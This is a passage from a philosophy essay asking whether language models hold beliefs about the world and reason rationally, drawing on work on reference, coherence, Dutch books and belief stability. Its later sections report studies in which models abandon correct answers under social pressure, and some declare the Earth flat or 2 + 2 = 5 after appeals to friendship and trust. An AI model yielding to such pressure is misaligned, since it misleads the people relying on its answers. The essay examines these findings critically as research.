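Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use *externalism* about reference to offer a different account of how text connects to the world. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and not just on what the speaker knows. In their example, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete, when in fact Gödel did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because its use goes back to Peano through a chain of other speakers. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

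A language model's training text has this kind of history, so the model's word "Peano" may also refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. For a word to refer, its speaker may need to belong to a community that uses it, or at least intend to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model meets either condition. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything.

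If the word "Paris" refers to Paris when ChatGPT states a conclusion, it presumably also does when ChatGPT states a reason. That would help to explain how ChatGPT could have premises about the world, although reference alone doesn't supply good evidence.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment that bears on evidence. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply. He gradually becomes competent in English. The example is meant to show that Izzy can refer to things he has never encountered. Most people would probably also say that he has learned a lot about those things, and would not accuse him of confusing words with things. But Izzy is human, and we may be assuming that he brings a mind capable of making sense of the text. Stoljar and Zhang would have to explain what his mind contributes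 that ChatGPT's training could not provide.

### Images, tools and written reasoning

Newer systems receive more than text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which process images and words in one network and represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" similarly. A premise such as "the animal in this photograph has stripes" isn't about words. Stoljar and Zhang could say that the model really has beliefs about pixels, but by the same reasoning people would have beliefs only about patterns of light on the retina. The reply from images is limited, though, because most of what a chatbot knows about history or law still comes from text. If rationality is defined by what a system does in most cases, a few good inferences from photographs are not enough.

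A web page that ChatGPT finds during a conversation is still text, but by then the model can already use English, so Cappelen and Dever's objection to treating training data as testimony doesn't apply. Tools can also provide evidence that isn't testimony. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models that write programs, run tests on them and revise them when the tests fail. The message that a test has failed arrives as tokens, but the program's failure caused it, much as the temperature causes the reading on a thermometer. The message supports the conclusion that the program has a fault, regardless of how often people write that on the internet.

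Users can supply premises about the world too. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn one at random. ChatGPT put the chance that it was red at 99.9%. When they added that the marble was small, ChatGPT lowered the chance to zero, as the premises entail.

Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Cappelen and Dever asked Claude how many ways a four-person race can finish if exactly two people tie. There are 6 ways to choose the tied pair and 6 ways to order that pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 36. Claude could give this answer and these steps, which are about runners.

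The steps a model writes may not be its premise beliefs. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), reasoning tokens help to produce the answer and can sometimes be read as logical steps towards it, but they are not a faithful explanation of the computation. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Some models did better after training on nonsensical steps. A list of good premises about runners is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model reasoned from them.

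### A proof that a computer has checked

Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because in a valid proof the premises entail the conclusion. The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and bounded linear operators transform such a space without stretching any vector by more than a fixed factor. A nontrivial invariant subspace is a part of the space, other than the zero vector alone or the whole, that the operator never moves anything out of. As *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), Anthropic posted a five-page paper on December 2, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer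 is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. According to the same article, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

If the model believed the premises of this proof and drew its conclusion from them, it made correct inferences by Stoljar and Zhang's definition. They can't easily say that the model relied on how often people write the answer, since nobody had known the answer. They could say that it relied on subtler patterns in how mathematicians write proofs, but such patterns would have to be close to the rules of valid reasoning to produce a new proof that passes a checker.

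The proof is less useful for showing that the model thinks about operators. A proof checker works entirely with symbols, because whether one line follows from another depends only on their form. A system whose beliefs were all about strings of symbols could correctly infer that one string is derivable from others, and Stoljar and Zhang already allow for correct inferences about tokens. Mathematics is unusual in that getting the symbols right guarantees getting the subject right, which isn't the case for questions such as what the capital of France is.

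Gottlieb and colleagues have a reply that would apply to the proof even if its premises were about operators. They argue that a system can have a capacity that involves inference without itself making any inferences. Their example is vision. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the visual system has to infer which one is there. But nobody thinks that a person who sees a chair has inferred it, because the inference was made by her visual system and not by her. Likewise, a language model might play chess or write code using inferences made by some component rather than by the model itself.

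The reply does block a quick argument that a system must reason because it produced a valid proof. The checker examines only the finished proof, which would be equally valid if the model had produced it by chance. The comparison with vision is less convincing for long written reasoning. A person can't inspect the steps by which her visual system identifies a chair, or correct one partway through, but a model that writes out its work receives each line as input for the next and can go back and change a line that fails. It is also unclear which component would do the inferring for the model, since the whole network helps produce each token.

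Research on how models work internally could help to decide this. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers don't bind variables, meaning they don't attach a value to a symbol and carry it through a calculation as a rule of logic requires. Millière and Buckner describe a later experiment in which a transformer trained on simple programs learned to bind variables, whatever the variables and values were. They caution that results from such specially trained networks may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text, in which knowledge about the subject can override a general procedure for logic.

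Stoljar and Zhang could borrow the reply about capacities, but it would change their argument. If ChatGPT makes no inferences of its own, it can't make bad ones, including use-mention mistakes. It would still fail to be rational, but only because it was arational, and Stoljar and Zhang would have to show that nothing can think purely by association.

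## Inconsistent answers, fragmented belief and newer models

A sceptic who gives up the evidence premise can still argue that ChatGPT isn't rational because its answers are inconsistent. The argument would have the same form as before, with coherence replacing responsiveness to evidence. Thinkers are by nature mostly coherent, ChatGPT would not be coherent if it thought, and so it doesn't think. Stoljar and Zhang don't argue this way, because their definition of rationality leaves coherence out. But the premise that thinkers are mostly coherent has some appeal, since Davidson's linguist could never work out what people believed if they affirmed and denied the same things at random.

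People contradict themselves too, so a few embarrassing examples prove little. The sceptic needs to show that ChatGPT's answers clash systematically.

### Why perfect coherence is out of reach

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some incoherence follows from how language models choose their words. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model divides its confidence among three views of how likely they are.

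| View | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each view is coherent, because its figure for "A or B" is the sum of its figures for A and B. But the model can still give incoherent answers if someone asks about A, B and "A or B" in separate conversations and it always gives its most likely answer. It gives 30% for A and 40% for B, as in the first view. For "A or B" it gives 30%, because the second and third views share that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. Its answers therefore rate "A or B" as less likely than B alone.

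A gambler could exploit this with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If each bet pays $100, the model will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. This leaves it $40 down, and it must pay out on the third bet anything it wins on the first two. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and say 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Goldstein derives a similar result for choices, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

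The argument applies only if the model spreads its probability over several answers. It would not apply to a model that first worked out the average and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". Goldstein replies that training favours spreading the probability, because that is the best way to predict varied text. However, developers also train chatbots to give good answers, and this training may favour answering with the average.

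Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only perfect coherence. A model could lose money to a clever gambler and still give answers that mostly fit together. A plausible coherence premise can't require more than that, because people have biases too, which is why Stoljar and Zhang require coherence only "by and large". Goldstein doubts that models meet even this standard. He thinks human errors are noise or particular biases that disturb an underlying tendency to act on beliefs and desires, whereas a model follows its token probabilities. But we can't tell how well a model's answers fit together just from knowing what mechanism produces them, just as we can't tell how coherent people are just from knowing about neurons. Goldstein accepts that the extent of the incoherence is an open question, and suggests measuring whether models are coherent as often as people are.

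### Predicting many answers from one belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) made a measurement of this kind, but without a human comparison. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should predict how the model answers many different questions about it.

They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

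For each case, the researchers asked for 16 separate outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-step scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came in sets that posed the same choice in three ways. For example, the model might have to decide whether to screen the patient given a rule to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, whether to accept a bet that would win two points or lose one, and whether to screen if a missed case was twice as bad as a needless screening. Anyone who maximises expected value should give the same answer to all three.

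Smolin and Wilder then fitted a simple statistical model, in which z is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1:

logit P(yes to question j) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> logit(z), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). The two constants set how strong the belief must be before the language model tends to say yes, and how sharply it switches from no to yes. Because β<sub>j</sub> is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers inferred z from some of the answers in cases they had held back, and used it to predict the others.

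They tested nine models: Gemma 3 in three sizes (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Allowing two numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when both the domain and the way of posing the decision were new to the statistical model.

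The weaker models showed clear framing effects. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Their answers still rose and fell with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have something like degrees of belief but don't convert them consistently into numbers and choices. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, and a single stated probability from those models had more than 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

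The claim of systematic incoherence therefore looks false for the strongest models, at least for one-off judgements about uncertain yes-or-no questions. Goldstein mentions an earlier sign of the same trend. Some models that had learned "A is B" couldn't answer questions that relied on "B is A", and GPT-4 had this problem much less often than GPT-3. But the models Smolin and Wilder tested answered each question without anyone arguing with them.

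### Answers that change under pressure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

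The fall is striking but isn't obviously irrational. By Stoljar and Zhang's definition, "everyone else here says it was Palis" may well confirm "it was Palis", and a person who half-remembered the name might also give way. Giving way would be harder to justify in some of the other tests, where the added text contained only true statements about the wrong candidate.

In their main tests, Xu and colleagues used that model, its "Thinking" version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. All four have roughly 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. They also asked about eight related facts for each question, and found that a model's answers held up better when it knew those facts. Under pressure from other speakers, Qwen3-Thinking's accuracy fell by 11.3 points on the 35% of facts whose related facts it knew best, and by 22.6 points on the 35% whose related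 facts it knew worst.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the internal activity of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used probes to estimate how probable each model took a statement to be, alone and given other statements that the model didn't reject. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but its belief about Oslo is less stable if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The estimated probabilities were nearly coherent. Among beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones changed more when challenged in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This suggests that the changes in a model's answers aren't random, and that some of its beliefs have more support from its other beliefs, as some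 of ours do.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models much harder and on much more basic facts. They tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model was only repeating its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it, but gave no specific evidence for the claims.

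The first group of models, from October 2025, consisted of GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and two DeepSeek models. All eight gave way to appeals to friendship and trust. The second group, from February 2026, consisted of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, previews of Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, and two newer DeepSeek models. Every model in this group also gave way at some point, though some, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, resisted the appeals and gave way only after longer philosophical attacks.

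A model counted as "giving way" if it agreed with the false claim or suspended judgement about it in even one of five runs, so the results don't measure how often the models failed. The abstract of another version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concludes that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition", but the researchers didn't test any humans.

The two kinds of giving way should also be judged differently. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 declared the Earth flat after a user asked it to take a risk "just between us", but that request is no reason to believe anything about the Earth. A model that suspended judgement on the grounds that it had only learned patterns from text was responding to something very like the evidence premise, which some philosophers accept. A sensible person might admit that she couldn't answer the argument and still believe that the Earth is round. According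 to Sokol and colleagues, none of the models did this when it gave way.

### Several maps instead of one

People also act on inconsistent beliefs without ceasing to be believers. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines a person with these beliefs who points north at right angles to the street when he is on it, and along the track when he is on the train. He never acts on all three beliefs at once.

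Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were *fragmented*, meaning that they were divided into parts, each internally consistent, and that different parts guided his behaviour in different situations. Egan compares such a mind to an atlas with two maps of Princeton. He adds that a fragmented mind can be more rational than a unified one. If the evidence strongly supports a claim, someone who believes it in one fragment and suspends judgement in another responds to the evidence better than someone who consistently denies it.

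Claude appears to judge an answer by a different route from the one it would use to produce it, which might allow for fragmented belief. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow. They found components that directly checked whether "banana" and "yellow" fitted together, with one group responding to a match and another to a mismatch. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the statement. When they weakened the internal signal for "yellow" and added one for "red", the answer changed from yes to no. The same components seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

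The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes the two mechanisms as unconnected. It quotes Josh Batson, one of the researchers, who compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17. He says we shouldn't ask what the book really thinks, because it's a book.

The experiment doesn't support that strong a conclusion. The components that checked the statement used the model's internal features for bananas, and the researchers didn't report that the two routes gave different answers. People have separate routes too. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. She has the information for one task but not the other, and nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about the film.

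However, appeals to fragmented belief can explain away too much inconsistency. If a model's answer is that the Earth is round in one conversation and flat in the next, we could attribute a round-Earth fragment and a flat-Earth fragment to it. If we may add a fragment for every prompt, even random answers will count as expressing coherent beliefs, and describing the model's beliefs will only restate its answers. Egan recognises this danger and says that some possible behaviour must count against attributing any beliefs at all.

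We can reasonably require a fragment to predict answers other than those that led us to posit it. Lewis's fragments do, since anyone who knows that he is on the train can predict which way he will point for Canada. Batson's book doesn't, because we can't predict page 17 from page 5. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models do well without fragments, as one number covers 16 prompts. GPT-4o's flat Earth is a harder case. After giving way, the model explained that ships recede without dipping below the horizon and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. These answers fit together, but Sokol and colleagues admit that the model may only have been reasoning from a supposition. It would help to know whether the flat Earth affected the model's answers outside the story, such as its estimate of a flight time.

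### Model, conversation or persona

Two answers are inconsistent only if the same believer gave both. The believer might be the underlying model with its fixed weights, a single conversation with that model, or a persona (a character the model may adopt in many conversations). If each conversation is a separate believer, a chatbot that answers "Paris" in one and "Lyon" in another is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Goldstein's Dutch book would also be much weaker, because within one conversation, a model that has given 30% for A and 40% for B can use those answers to give 70% for "A or B".

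Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's answers depend on the particular conversation. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. But answers given after one line of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another.

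So neither the model nor the conversation holds all the beliefs, at least for these two systems. It seems best to attribute the background knowledge shared across conversations to the model, and the judgement about a particular case to the conversation in which it is made. The experiment didn't vary the persona, so it gives no reason to prefer attributing the beliefs to the persona.

Treating the conversation as the believer doesn't explain away the inconsistency of the models that Sokol and colleagues tested, because they changed their answers within one conversation. Still, someone who says one thing now and another later may have changed her mind. Whether that change was rational depends on whether she had a good reason for it, which can't be settled by coherence alone.

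### Coherence without good evidence

Stoljar and Zhang could accept all these coherence results and keep their argument. Smolin and Wilder measured how a model's answers relate to one another, not what the answers are based on. If a model always picked as the werewolf the player whose name came first alphabetically, its probabilities, votes and bets could match perfectly, but it would have no evidence for any of them.

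Smolin and Wilder checked whether a model's decisions contained information about the true outcome that its inferred belief left out, and for capable models they found little. This supports treating the inferred belief as a good summary of what the model used in deciding, but it doesn't show that the model used good evidence. On Stoljar and Zhang's view, a model's beliefs about a patient's kidneys could be completely consistent and still all rest on facts about which words tend to appear near "kidney disease".
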